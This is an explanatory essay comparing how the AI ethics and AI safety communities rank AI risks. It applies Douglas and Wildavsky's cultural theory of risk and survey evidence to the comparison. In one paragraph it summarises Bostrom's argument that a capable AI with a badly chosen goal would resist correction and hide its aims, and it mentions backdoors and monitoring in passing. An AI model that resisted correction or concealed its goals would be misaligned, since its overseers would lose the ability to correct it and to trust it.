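# Why AI ethics and AI safety communities rank risks so differently

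## The two communities and what it means to rank a risk

People who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which harms deserve attention first. The AI ethics community prioritises the harms of systems already in use, such as biased decisions about credit or prison sentences, surveillance, exploited labour and the concentration of power in a few companies. The AI safety community prioritises preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI, including one in which people lose control of the technology. Its gravest concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Both communities include academics, engineers and campaigners.

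The division into two communities is a simplification. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that the two camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people with a stake in the argument, including security professionals, open-source developers and the "accelerationists" who want faster AI development. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide to American AI politics, counts six factions, of which AI safety and AI ethics are only two. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reports having tried for years to work in both fields, though with his heart mostly in safety. The two labels are still useful as names for two orders of priority, as long as readers don't infer from them what a given person believes about the technology.

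### Origins, institutions and vocabulary

The worry behind AI safety is nearly as old as AI research. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good warned that once a machine surpassed every human in intelligence, it could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces this idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it sudden, serious attention.

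Bostrom's argument, as Häggström sets it out, rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very capable machine need not have decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for nearly any final goal. Together, the theses imply that a sufficiently capable system with a badly chosen goal would have reason to resist correction, and perhaps to hide its aims until it no longer needed to. "Alignment" is the field's name for giving AI systems goals that fit human values. Häggström sends newcomers to Bostrom's book or to *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

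AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias and fairness, together with machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Its typical cases are harms that have already happened. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 about racial bias in US software for assessing offenders, which led to harsher sentences for African-Americans. Many in the field think such a system reproduces, and often amplifies, existing inequalities, so they doubt that better engineering alone will fix it.

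The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is probably the field's best-known figure. She co-led Google's ethical AI team before founding the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Satyanarayana's *Timnit Gebru* (2026) describes as an independent organisation doing "community-rooted" research. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her in 2020 over a paper that warned of the financial and environmental costs of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and of their tendency to promote racism.

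Both fields developed institutions from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to put AI into practical use, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). AI ethics has two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both running since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its work appears as preprints and blog posts, which makes the two literatures awkward to compare. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers from the two conferences with 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

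The vocabularies differed sharply. Only the ethics papers dealt with racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition or recourse (a person's means of challenging an automated decision), while only the safety papers used words for catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model) and errors on inputs unlike the training data. Some of this contrast must come from the sampling, since a fairness conference selects for papers about fairness. The overlap is more informative, because both fields worry about systems that nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks and weak governance, but usually for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers want explanations that people affected by a decision can act on, while safety researchers want to see inside a model to monitor and control it.

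The two communities also use some of the same words differently, which causes confusion. Gage observes that "safety" means extinction risk to one community, and bias and discrimination to the other. Bristow and colleagues note that AI ethics researchers use "existential" more broadly, applying it to threats to the existence of particular people or communities.

### A short history of the dispute

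The quarrel became public soon after Bostrom's book. In a 2016 opinion piece for *The New York Times*, Crawford dismissed fears of superintelligence as "hand-wringing" and "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". This was an early statement of the distraction argument, which claims that focusing on existential risk takes attention and resources from present harms. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had expressed a different kind of scepticism in 2015, when he said he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

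In 2018, Baum named the two sides "presentists", who thought attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who thought it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI. These categories do not match today's communities very well. Baum's presentists included many engineers who avoided talk of human-level machines because it sounded unscientific, and who saw social consequences as other people's responsibility. His futurists included researchers whose main ambition was to build such machines. Baum thought it would be better to separate people who pursue AI for its intellectual interest from people who care about its effects on society, which would have put Crawford and Bostrom on the same side.

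That realignment did not happen, and in 2023 the division became much more visible. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter drew over 30,000 signatures, but also angry criticism from researchers who were themselves working to reduce AI's harms. They thought it focused on speculative dangers and disregarded the damage the industry was already doing. In May, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and it drew the same objections.

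Some positions have barely changed since. In an October interview with Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru called claims of existential risk overblown and said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that companies are bending the rules in their own favour. The science writer Ball likewise attributes the extinction story to the AI industry in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

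The alliances around the two communities have shifted much more. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as from the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which campaign on the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on plans for a joint event with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Such alliances are weak evidence that their members rank risks the same way, because a teachers' union and Pause AI can want the same law for different reasons.

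There are also splits. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) attacks the movement, which has long-standing links to AI safety, for its closeness to AI companies. The two communities also differ in political spending. According to Gage, AI safety was one of three factions that spent heavily on the American midterm elections of November 2026, while AI ethics had influence but spent nothing on politics.

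### Capabilities, impacts and the trouble with "near-term"

For years, people usually described the dispute as "near-term" against "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these labels conflate four separate choices, each a matter of degree. Researchers can focus on present systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities), on effects on society now or far in the future (impacts), on well-understood problems or speculative ones (certainty), and on problems of every size or only very large ones (extremity).

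People most often confuse capabilities with impacts, since both involve time. Algorithmic bias in a hiring tool is an immediate impact of a present capability, but present capabilities can also have distant impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether injustices from the algorithms of their day could harden into irreversible inequality, and whether data-hungry applications were permanently changing what people expect of privacy. These questions don't fit neatly under "near-term" or "long-term", and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that researchers were neglecting them for that reason. They also classified institutions by capability and impact. The AI Now Institute, a research group with which Crawford published, focused on the immediate impacts of current systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, concentrated on the long-run impacts of AI at every level of capability.

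The labels "near-term" and "long-term" fit even worse now that expectations about the technology have changed. Häggström recalls that the most ambitious forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen to under ten years, and he proposed dropping "long-term" altogether. Bristow and colleagues observe that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future. They add that "near-term" can imply that people who work on these problems are short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters the people it describes.

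When an AI catastrophe seemed a century away, prioritizing it required unusual concern for people not yet born. Someone who expects it within five or ten years can prioritize it without that concern, because most of the potential victims are already alive.

### The parts of a ranking

A risk ranking orders dangers by how much attention or effort each should get. Readers can easily confuse it with a list of dangers ordered by likelihood or size. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that he considers the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent action. His judgment about which threat is more serious does not determine where the next research grant should go, which depends on at least six things.

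Probability is the most obvious factor, and Bristow and colleagues say it is arguably a root of the whole disagreement. People in AI safety generally think continued progress will eventually make it possible to build agents that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics generally think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or nil.

Severity is how bad the event would be if it happened. Multiplying it by probability gives expected harm, which is why a small chance of a vast disaster can outrank a smaller harm that is certain. For Baum's futurists, any nonzero probability that AI kills everyone is enough to justify attention. But this reasoning applies just as well to nuclear war, and Baum concedes that for such people advanced AI competes for attention with other potential catastrophes more than with racial bias.

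Rankings also depend on who bears the harm. Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in the safety research agenda, which aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. The ethics agenda gives extra weight to people who already carry more than their share of society's burdens. Both agendas can claim to be about equality. Baum notes the irony that the principle that all lives count equally underlies opposition to racial bias, but also leads futurists to set racial bias aside in favour of the much larger number of people who might live later.

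A standard of evidence determines what counts as a reason to act, and Ng's Mars remark concerns this standard. Someone can decline to act on an argument about future machines because they believe nobody can estimate how likely its conclusion is, even if they don't think it improbable. Others reply that waiting for documented cases is a poor policy for a disaster that might happen only once.

Tractability is whether effort would make a difference. Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example from 2016, when the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that superhuman AI was no threat because experts did not expect it soon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and tractable it was to work on the problem then, which neither the survey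 nor the reply addressed.

Finally, neglect is how little others are already doing about a problem. It can lead a researcher to choose a problem regardless of its size. Prunkl and Whittlestone say they chose their own area, the medium- and long-run effects of fairly ordinary AI, mainly because others had neglected it.

### A worked reversal

Suppose Maya and Tom have one grant to award. They agree on all the facts about present AI systems and on the two hazards they are considering.

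The first hazard is certain. Over the next ten years, faulty software will wrongly stop welfare payments to 100,000 people. Maya and Tom count the harm to each person as one-fiftieth of a death, for a total of 2,000 "death-equivalents". The grant would prevent half of the errors, which would avert 1,000 death-equivalents.

The second hazard is an AI catastrophe that would kill a billion people. Its probability over the same ten years is 1 in 10,000, so the expected toll is 100,000 deaths. The grant would reduce that probability by one part in 200, which would prevent 500 expected deaths. Maya therefore funds the work on welfare software, where the grant's expected benefit is twice as large.

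Tom accepts every figure, but for each person killed he also counts four people who would have lived later if the catastrophe had not happened. This multiplies the saving from the second grant by five, to 2,500, and reverses the order. This is the only point on which the two disagree, and no fact about present or future AI would settle it.

Other single changes to Maya's reckoning would have done the same:

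| Change to Maya's figures | Saving, welfare software | Saving, catastrophe | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 | Welfare software |
| Four future people count for each death | 1,000 | 2,500 | Catastrophe |
| Probability is 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe would kill 5 billion | 1,000 | 2,500 | Catastrophe |
| Grant cuts the probability by 1 part in 40 | 1,000 | 2,500 | Catastrophe |
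| Others already fund repairs, so the grant prevents only a tenth of the errors | 200 | 500 | Catastrophe |

Tom's ranking is just as easy to overturn. If he decided that harm to people who are already poor should count three times as much, the welfare software would score 3,000 and return to the top. If he instead adopted a strict rule of evidence and acted only on hazards with recorded cases, the catastrophe would score zero, however severe it was.

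Someone who saw only Tom's final order could not tell which of these judgments lay behind it. The same is true of the two communities' rankings, which makes the difference between them harder to explain than it looks. A theory that predicts who fears AI catastrophe has to specify whether it explains people's estimates of probability, the weight they give to different victims, or the evidence they demand. It has to explain the order of priorities in AI ethics as well as in AI safety.

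The explanation also has to cover why estimates of catastrophe and views about whose lives deserve special concern tend to go together in the communities Bristow and colleagues describe. There is no logical link between a low estimate and special concern for the worst off, or between a high estimate and concern for future generations. Some people combine a low estimate with concern for future generations, and a good explanation should leave room for them. It also has to account for why the dispute has lasted. Forecasts of the time left until transformative AI shrank from decades to years, yet Gebru's objection in 2026 was still close to Crawford's in 2016.

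## Cultural theory: how social organisation may select which dangers people fear

Estimates of catastrophe and views about victims tend to go together. Cultural theory's explanation is that people take both from the kind of group they live and work in. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied this idea to the rise of environmentalism in the United States. They started from the fact that nobody can know about every danger, let alone guard against them all. People therefore have to select which dangers to fear, and they thought the selection depended on how people organised themselves.

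The philosopher Ian Hacking retells one of the book's examples in his review for The New York Review of Books. A people in Zaire suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but they singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning to worry about. Wildavsky (1982) observed a similar selectiveness among Americans in *Pollution as Moral Coercion*. People who worried most about foreign attack tended to worry less about pollution, and people who wanted tough action on street crime were less concerned about unequal incomes. Nothing about the dangers themselves explains why greater fear of attack should go with less fear of pollution.

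### From taboo to risk

Douglas studied taboos before she turned to risk. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believed that contact with women made cattle sicken and die. Tansey and O'Riordan (1999), in *Cultural theory and risk*, point out that the danger to cattle was real, but that the Hima's explanation of it also kept men and women in separate roles. Similarly, bad water was a constant danger in fourteenth-century Europe, but it became a political issue only when people persecuting Jews accused them of poisoning the wells.

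Douglas describes a "forensic" use of danger, in which people use a misfortune to hold someone to account. In *Risk and Blame*, Douglas (1992) gives the example of a woman's death that is explained in three ways, each of which supports a different kind of community. In one community, the mourners conclude that she broke a taboo, and they carry out a purification ritual. In another, they say that a rival's magic was stronger than hers, and they seek compensation or revenge. In a third, they blame an enemy of the community, perhaps a hidden traitor, and set out to find and punish that person.

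For years Douglas thought that modern societies had mostly escaped this habit, because they had learned the real causes of harm from science. She changed her mind after people began to attack technology itself as a source of danger. Wildavsky also pushed her, asking whether all her anthropology was "just museum stuff". People in rich countries were living longer than before but felt more at risk, and Douglas and Wildavsky concluded that the reason must be social.

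### Grid, group and the four ways of life

Douglas classified social life along two dimensions. "Group" is the strength of a person's ties to a collective that has a clear boundary. "Grid" is the extent to which rules and ranks prescribe a person's role. Put briefly, group limits whom people deal with, and grid limits how they deal with them. A regiment is high on both, while a trader in an open market is low on both. The combinations give four ways of life, and Wildavsky's account of them implies a different list of dangers for each:

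| Way of life | Grid | Group | Dangers it stresses | Dangers it plays down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | High | High | Foreign attack, crime, people stepping outside their roles | Technology that recognised experts control |
| Egalitarian | Low | High | Pollution, technological catastrophe, inequality | Street crime, foreign enemies |
| Individualist | Low | Low | Controls on trade and private choice | Pollution and other side effects of industry |
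| Fatalist | High | Low | None in particular, since misfortune is luck | None in particular |

Hierarchists and individualists are both optimistic about technology, but for different reasons. Hierarchists expect their hierarchy to last, so they trust later generations to correct today's mistakes. Individualists see risk as opportunity, because without uncertainty there would be no rewards for guessing right. Wildavsky thought this explained why communists and capitalists agreed about technology but little else. Egalitarians distrust large technologies because they distrust the large, unequal organisations that build them.

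Fatalists live under rules they had no part in making and have no group to back them. Some theorists leave them out. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, admits that he has never understood how fatalism could be a group's way of life.

Later theorists added a view of nature to each type. Egalitarians see nature as fragile, so that a small disturbance could cause disaster, while individualists see it as able to recover from almost anything. Hierarchists think it is robust within limits, which experts must find and enforce. Fatalists see it as unpredictable. These views matter because evidence about a new hazard is usually incomplete, and people fill the gaps with assumptions about how much disturbance nature can withstand.

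### How blame holds a group together

The theory's mechanism is easiest to see in an egalitarian group. Suppose forty volunteers are campaigning against a nuclear power station. Nobody is in charge or paid, so anyone can leave at any time. Members who think others are doing less than their share threaten to quit. The group responds by insisting that everyone be equal and take part in everything, which makes it even harder for anyone to lead.

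A shared danger from outside can hold such a group together, but only if no simple repair would end it. If a company replaces a faulty valve, the volunteers have no reason to stay. But no repair is enough when the danger is to human life itself, and leaving the campaign then looks like desertion. It also helps if the harm is hard to disprove, as with a disaster that has not happened yet but may still be coming. If one hazard turns out to be negligible, campaigners can find another.

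Finally, the danger must be somebody's fault. When the volunteers blame the company's greed and the government's complicity, they draw a line between the decent people inside the group and the corrupt ones outside. Anyone who doubts the danger now seems to be siding with the company. The doubters drift away, the remaining members confirm one another's fears, and the group becomes more united and more alarmed. Douglas expects a group's dangers to fall into such patterns spontaneously, without anyone planning it.

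The other ways of life use danger too. According to Wildavsky, hierarchies constantly invent dangers in women taking on men's roles or children challenging their parents. Tansey and O'Riordan give the example of HIV in the 1980s, when many people linked the disease to the supposed immorality of gay men. Individualists are less inclined to give orders, so they tell people there is no alternative because the money has run out.

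### Centre and border

*Risk and Culture* divides American society into a "centre" of markets and hierarchies, in practice big business and big government, and a "border" of voluntary protest groups. The centre is complacent about new dangers, while the border is alarmed by them. Douglas and Wildavsky call the border groups "sects" because they saw the same structure in religious communities such as the Amish. On their account, the Depression, the Second World War and the rise of communism had concentrated power in the centre. The Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal then discredited the centre, and the border grew.

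The best illustration of the theory is a split in the American conservation movement. The Sierra Club, an old and increasingly hierarchical organisation, grew rapidly under one leader until traditional members, who feared that growth would change the club's character, outvoted him. He left and founded Friends of the Earth, which was officially egalitarian. It campaigned against pollution, while the Sierra Club went on hiking and protecting wilderness. People from the same movement had ended up in different kinds of organisation that focused on different dangers. But this is only one case, and the leader may already have cared more about pollution before he left. Hacking, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, praised its anecdotes but called its theoretical map "scanty and ill-tested".

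The book angered many environmentalists, who took it to mean that they had imagined the dangers. Douglas denied this more than once, holding that a theory of why people select some dangers does not imply that those dangers are unreal. Hacking still thought that the book missed an obvious difference. Vegetables in a Hima's stomach do not make the cows ill, whatever the Hima believe, whereas most modern pollutants do cause discomfort or disease. He also pointed out that Douglas had taught for years in London, not far from a plant for processing liquefied gas. A British government report had put the chance of an accident there killing more than 1,500 people at one in a thousand per year, and sociology is not needed to explain why that is frightening.

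Wildavsky is harder to defend on this point than Douglas. He wrote of a "nonexistent increase" in damage to people and the environment and listed a "litany" of sectarian alarms. One was that the earth was exceeding its carbon budget. Sects may well have taken up that warning because it suited them, but climate science has since confirmed it.

Douglas later gave up the contrast between centre and border. The British scholar Perri 6 (the numeral is his surname) reports in *Elementary forms and their dynamics* (2014) that by the end of the 1980s she officially treated all four forms as equally stable and equally capable of going wrong. Research on water management in Nepal later persuaded her that her picture of sects had been "disparaging".

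### Placing the two AI communities

Placing the two AI communities on this map requires inferring their grid and group from what they publish and how they organise, which is much weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

The AI ethics community looks egalitarian. Its members trace the harms of AI to inequality and to the power of a few companies, much as the groups in *Risk and Culture* traced pollution to corrupt industry. Gebru's charge of regulatory capture blames powerful outsiders for the danger, as the theory predicts. Her move from Google to her own institute took her from the centre to the border. The field's doubts about engineering fixes resemble those of Wildavsky's sectarians, who wanted radical change and had little interest in repairs.

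However, Douglas and Wildavsky expected egalitarian groups to favour global, irreversible dangers over local ones. AI ethics researchers have mostly done the opposite. They study documented harms to particular people, and many of them reject warnings about extinction, the one AI danger that is both global and irreversible. A defender of the theory could reply that blame matters more than scale. Gebru and other critics associate talk of extinction with the AI companies, so a group that opposes those companies has a reason to reject it. This is plausible, but it revises the theory after its prediction failed.

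The AI safety community is harder to place, and there is a case for three of the four types.

The AI safety community resembles a sect in its choice of danger. Human extinction is global and irreversible, and nobody can disprove it in advance. Groups such as Pause AI direct their warnings at companies and governments they consider reckless. Williams's attack on effective altruism's ties to the industry looks like the kind of quarrel over purity that divides sects. But sects keep their distance from the centre, whereas many AI safety researchers work at AI companies and their faction spends heavily on elections.

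The AI safety community also resembles a hierarchy of experts. Its interest in monitoring and control suits people who think the world is safe within limits that specialists can find. According to *Risk and Culture*, hierarchies dread a change in the structure of society above all, and few changes would be greater than humans losing control to machines. Wildavsky's hierarchies also have obligations to future generations, as many people in AI safety believe they themselves do. But his hierarchies are optimistic about technology. A hierarchist could make an exception for extinction, since it would leave no later generation to correct the mistake.

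The individualist interpretation starts from the community's ties to the technology industry. Individualists see risk as opportunity, and a company that warns about dangerous AI while selling what it calls a safer version is treating risk that way. Critics such as Ball believe something similar about the extinction story. But individualists would be expected to play down any danger that invites restrictions on business, and the 2023 open letter asked for a pause. Accelerationists fit the individualist type much better.

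### Observations that would separate the three

The three interpretations imply different things about life inside the community, and about how its members would react to getting what they asked for:

| Interpretation | Life inside the group | Reaction when companies adopt the requested safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sect | Weak leaders, frequent splits, pressure to cut ties with AI companies | New and larger demands |
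| Hierarchy | Rank and credentials decide who speaks for the group | Satisfaction, if recognised experts are in charge |
| Individualist | Members change employers freely and start rival projects | Satisfaction, if companies remain free to compete |

The last column comes partly from *Risk and Culture*, which predicts that sects will make new demands faster as the public comes to share their views. New demands alone wouldn't identify a sect, because a researcher who had examined the safeguards and found them inadequate would also ask for more. An observer would also need to find weak leadership and strong boundaries, and to measure those separately. Jonathan Gross and Steve Rayner, working in Douglas's tradition, suggested indicators such as how often members meet and the share of their time they spend in the group, but acknowledged that such figures would be extremely difficult to collect.

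Another test would follow people who change jobs, because cultural theorists disagree about whether a new setting changes people's views. Douglas thought people look for consistency, so someone from a hierarchical family will choose a hierarchical workplace. Rayner thought people "flit like butterflies" between settings and change their arguments as they go. Suppose a campaigner from Pause AI joins an AI company. If Rayner is right, the campaigner's ranking of risks should change after the move. If Douglas is right, it should stay the same, or change first and prompt the move. Kahan notes that a clean test would have to assign people to institutions at random, because people choose workplaces that suit them, and he doubts that the results would support Rayner.

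The AI safety community may contain more than one type of social organisation. Rayner studied a hospital where surgeons worked in a competitive, individualist culture while radiation safety officers worked in a hierarchical one. AI safety could be similar, with sects among its campaigners, hierarchies among its policy experts and individualists in its start-ups. This seems the most realistic picture, but if it is right, different social structures have produced the same top priority, and the theory no longer explains why the community puts catastrophe first.

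### Can the theory fit anything?

A theory that can place one community in three of its four boxes may be too flexible to explain much. If the two sides had swapped positions, AI ethics researchers would warn that greedy corporations are about to build a machine that will kill everyone, and AI safety researchers, with their links to the industry, would reply that the technology is manageable. Cultural theory would explain this dispute easily, and better than it explains the real one, because the dispute would look just like the argument over nuclear power that *Risk and Culture* describes.

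Defenders reply that critics expect too much of the typology. Tansey and O'Riordan stress that it compares social settings and was never meant to determine what each individual believes. They want detailed case studies of how particular groups argue and allocate blame. Kahan instead measures individuals' worldviews with survey questions, which at least forces him to make predictions that can fail. Both replies are reasonable, but they lead to different theories, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

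This flexibility is a bigger problem when analysts infer a group's structure from its opinions. The reasoning is circular if an analyst calls the AI ethics community egalitarian because its members write about inequality, and then says that they write about inequality because they are egalitarian. Perri 6 thinks that the label "egalitarian" encourages this mistake. Douglas came to prefer "enclave", a word for any group with strong boundaries and few internal ranks, whatever its politics.

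This correction removes much of the evidence for the obvious placement, which depends on AI ethics researchers forming a closed group without ranks. There are reasons to doubt that they do. Reviewers at their conferences decide what counts as good work, whereas AI safety work is commonly published in blog posts, which anyone can write. On that measure alone, AI safety has a lower grid than AI ethics.

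### Function without a cause?

Another objection is to Douglas and Wildavsky's claim that groups hold certain fears because those fears keep the group together. Even if the fears have this effect, that doesn't explain why the group came to hold them.

Douglas knew about this problem and tried to solve it in *How Institutions Think* (1986). She borrowed conditions from the social theorist Jon Elster for when a behaviour can be explained by its effect on a group. The effect must benefit the group, the members must neither intend it nor recognise that their behaviour causes it, and it must in turn keep the behaviour going. Fear of catastrophe may well unite AI safety researchers, for example, but under the last condition their unity explains the fear only if it also helps to sustain it.

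Douglas then gave three linked explanations of how a group without authority survives. Hacking found a mistake in each in the London Review of Books. In the first, Douglas had put what she wanted to explain where the effect meant to explain it belonged. In the second, she had put the feedback loop in the wrong place, which Hacking could correct. He thought the third was a series of non sequiturs, and he could not repair it.

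Defenders have proposed two ways to supply the missing cause. Perri 6 finds it in ritual, mainly the small routines of everyday interaction. In an AI research group, these might include answering some members' objections seriously and laughing at others'. Repetition strengthens the group's style of thinking until it goes too far, and disappointed members then turn to another way of organising. Kahan gives up the functional explanation and relies on psychological processes in individuals pursuing their own ends, so the group's pattern of fears emerges without serving any need of the group. He concedes that this conflicts with Douglas and Wildavsky's view.

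Either process could operate in an AI community. Researchers could look for either one by interviewing newcomers to both fields when they join and again a year later. If newcomers had dropped their doubts without encountering new arguments or evidence, the group would be a likely cause. But if they had changed their minds after reading Bostrom or a study of biased software, the arguments or evidence in those works would be enough to explain the change.

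### The theory turned on its authors

If social organisation shapes what people fear, it presumably also shapes what social scientists think about other people's fears. Douglas and Wildavsky partly accepted this and admitted a "bias toward the center". Wildavsky's bias is particularly visible. He published *Pollution as Moral Coercion* in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and advised libertarians that complaints of widespread pollution were an attack on their way of life. He played down pollution and blamed the alarm on a rival group, as his own theory predicts an individualist will.

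That does not make the theory false. Wildavsky wrote that every culture is a form of bias, and he could accept that his own was no exception. Douglas argued that risk analysts who claimed to have no bias were worse off, because they had no way to notice their own. Such an explanation may or may not count against a belief, but anyone who uses the theory has to apply it evenly. An AI ethics researcher who says that fear of extinction holds the AI safety community together has to consider whether anger at technology companies does the same for AI ethics, and the reverse applies to a safety researcher.

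Bias may also have affected the advice at the end of *Risk and Culture*. The book recommends strong, adaptable central institutions that can cope with whatever goes wrong. Hacking objected that this did not follow from the analysis, and that one could just as well conclude that a world of fast-changing technologies needs a constant supply of new sects to make people notice dangers in time. Douglas and Wildavsky were not entirely opposed to that idea, and warned that if the centre ignored its "shaggy prophets", it would lose the power to reform itself.

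## Surveys that test whether worldview predicts concern about AI

It is circular to infer a group's worldview from its fears and then use that worldview to explain the fears. Researchers can avoid this by measuring worldview with survey questions that don't mention the danger, then checking whether the answers predict what people fear. They began doing this around 1990 for hazards such as nuclear power and crime, and have since tried it with AI. Worldview usually predicts these fears, but often only weakly, and in a large American survey about AI, some results were the opposite of what the theory implies.

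### From grid and group to a questionnaire

Karl Dake, who published with Wildavsky, devised the questionnaire that most early tests used. He asked people how far they agreed with statements about society and scored their answers on four scales, one for each of the theory's ways of life. He then compared these scores with the same people's ratings of different risks. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, report that his results broadly fitted the theory. Egalitarians gave high ratings to technological and environmental risks, hierarchists to social deviance, and individualists to economic troubles. But the correlations were not very high. People who scored high for hierarchy tended to score high for individualism too, and many respondents did not belong clearly to one type.

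Kahan replaced the four scales with two. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism, so nobody can score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2011), treats the answers as signs of an underlying disposition, much as psychologists treat answers on an aptitude test. The researchers give little weight to any single answer. They check whether the answers form a consistent pattern, and then whether the pattern predicts anything else. Critics object that the two scales lack separate measures of hierarchy and fatalism.

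Both questionnaires leave out half of the original theory. Marris and colleagues point out that a full test would measure both people's worldviews and the grid and group of the settings they live in, then check whether the two match. Dake measured only the worldviews. Surveys like his can show that people's values predict their fears, but not that social organisation produced those values.

### Identity-protective reasoning and the white male effect

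Kahan proposes identity-protective reasoning as an alternative to Douglas and Wildavsky's functional explanation. He argues that people accept or dismiss claims about danger depending on whether the claims support the kind of society they prefer.

Suppose a man's standing among his friends depends partly on hunting and owning guns. If he accepted that guns endangered families like his, he would have to think less of his friends and himself. So he looks harder for flaws in studies that support this claim than in studies that contradict it. He may do this without noticing, even if his friends put no pressure on him.

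Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, used this mechanism to explain the "white male effect", the tendency of white men to fear many hazards less than women and minorities do. They surveyed 1,800 people and found that the influence of race and gender on perceived risk depended on worldview. They attribute the effect not to being white and male in itself, but to white men with hierarchical and individualistic values, who become sceptical when others say that activities central to their identity are harmful.

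Survey results also depend on which hazards researchers ask about. The Cultural Cognition Project (2012) argues that men look more tolerant of risk than women only when researchers leave out the hazards that frighten hierarchical and individualistic white men. Similarly, men might look less worried about AI in a survey about biased software and privacy than in one about losing control of advanced AI.

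### How much worldview explains

Critics of the theory mostly complain that worldview explains too little of the disagreement between people. Researchers usually measure how much it explains by the share of variance it accounts for.

Suppose four people rate the danger of nuclear power from 1 to 5, and their ratings are 1, 3, 3 and 5. Someone who knew nothing else about them would do best to guess the average, 3, for everyone. Those guesses would be off by 2, 0, 0 and 2. Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, and the squares add up to 8. Now suppose two of the people are individualists, who gave ratings of 1 and 3, and two are egalitarians, who gave 3 and 5. Guessing 2 for each individualist and 4 for each egalitarian would be off by 1 every time, so the squared errors would add up to 4. Knowing people's worldviews halves the total squared error, so worldview explains 50% of the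 variance.

Measured figures are far lower. Marris and colleagues interviewed 131 residents of Norwich, England, about thirteen hazards, including nuclear power, mugging and damage to the ozone layer. Each worldview was associated with the fears that the theory predicts, but worldview explained at most 14% of the variance in people's ratings. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg reviewed mainly European studies and put the figure at about 5%, which he considered very low. *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris, 1998) reports "very weak" correlations between 1,022 people's answers to Dake's questionnaire and their perceptions of 20 risks.

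In the Norwich survey, people's ratings of a hazard's qualities, such as how much dread it inspired, explained up to 50% of the variance. This comparison is a little unfair to cultural theory, because someone who has described nuclear power as dreadful has nearly called it risky already, whereas a question about how society should be organised is not about nuclear power.

Some defenders of the theory blame the weak results on the questionnaires, since unreliable scales hide real differences between people. Sjöberg calculated that correcting for this would raise his figure only from 5% to 7%. Douglas objected more fundamentally that surveys of individuals would always miss the social influences that mattered. Anyone who dismisses weak survey results on those grounds must also stop using strong ones as evidence for the theory.

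Some results have been stronger. In *The Role of Affect and Worldviews as Orienting Dispositions*, Peters and Slovic found that worldviews and emotionally charged images strongly predicted how people saw the risks of nuclear power. Worldviews helped predict support for nuclear power even after the analysis accounted for people's feelings. The theory may work better for nuclear power, which had been a political issue for decades, than for hazards such as food colourings.

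Worldview can make a visible difference between groups even if it explains only 5% of the variance in worry. Suppose half of a population is egalitarian and half individualist, and half of the whole population worries about some hazard. At 5%, about 61% of the egalitarians would be worried, against 39% of the individualists. But anyone who used worldview to guess whether a particular person was worried would still be wrong about 39% of the time, which is a reason to be very cautious about explaining an individual researcher's views this way.

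### The 2021 survey of attitudes to AI

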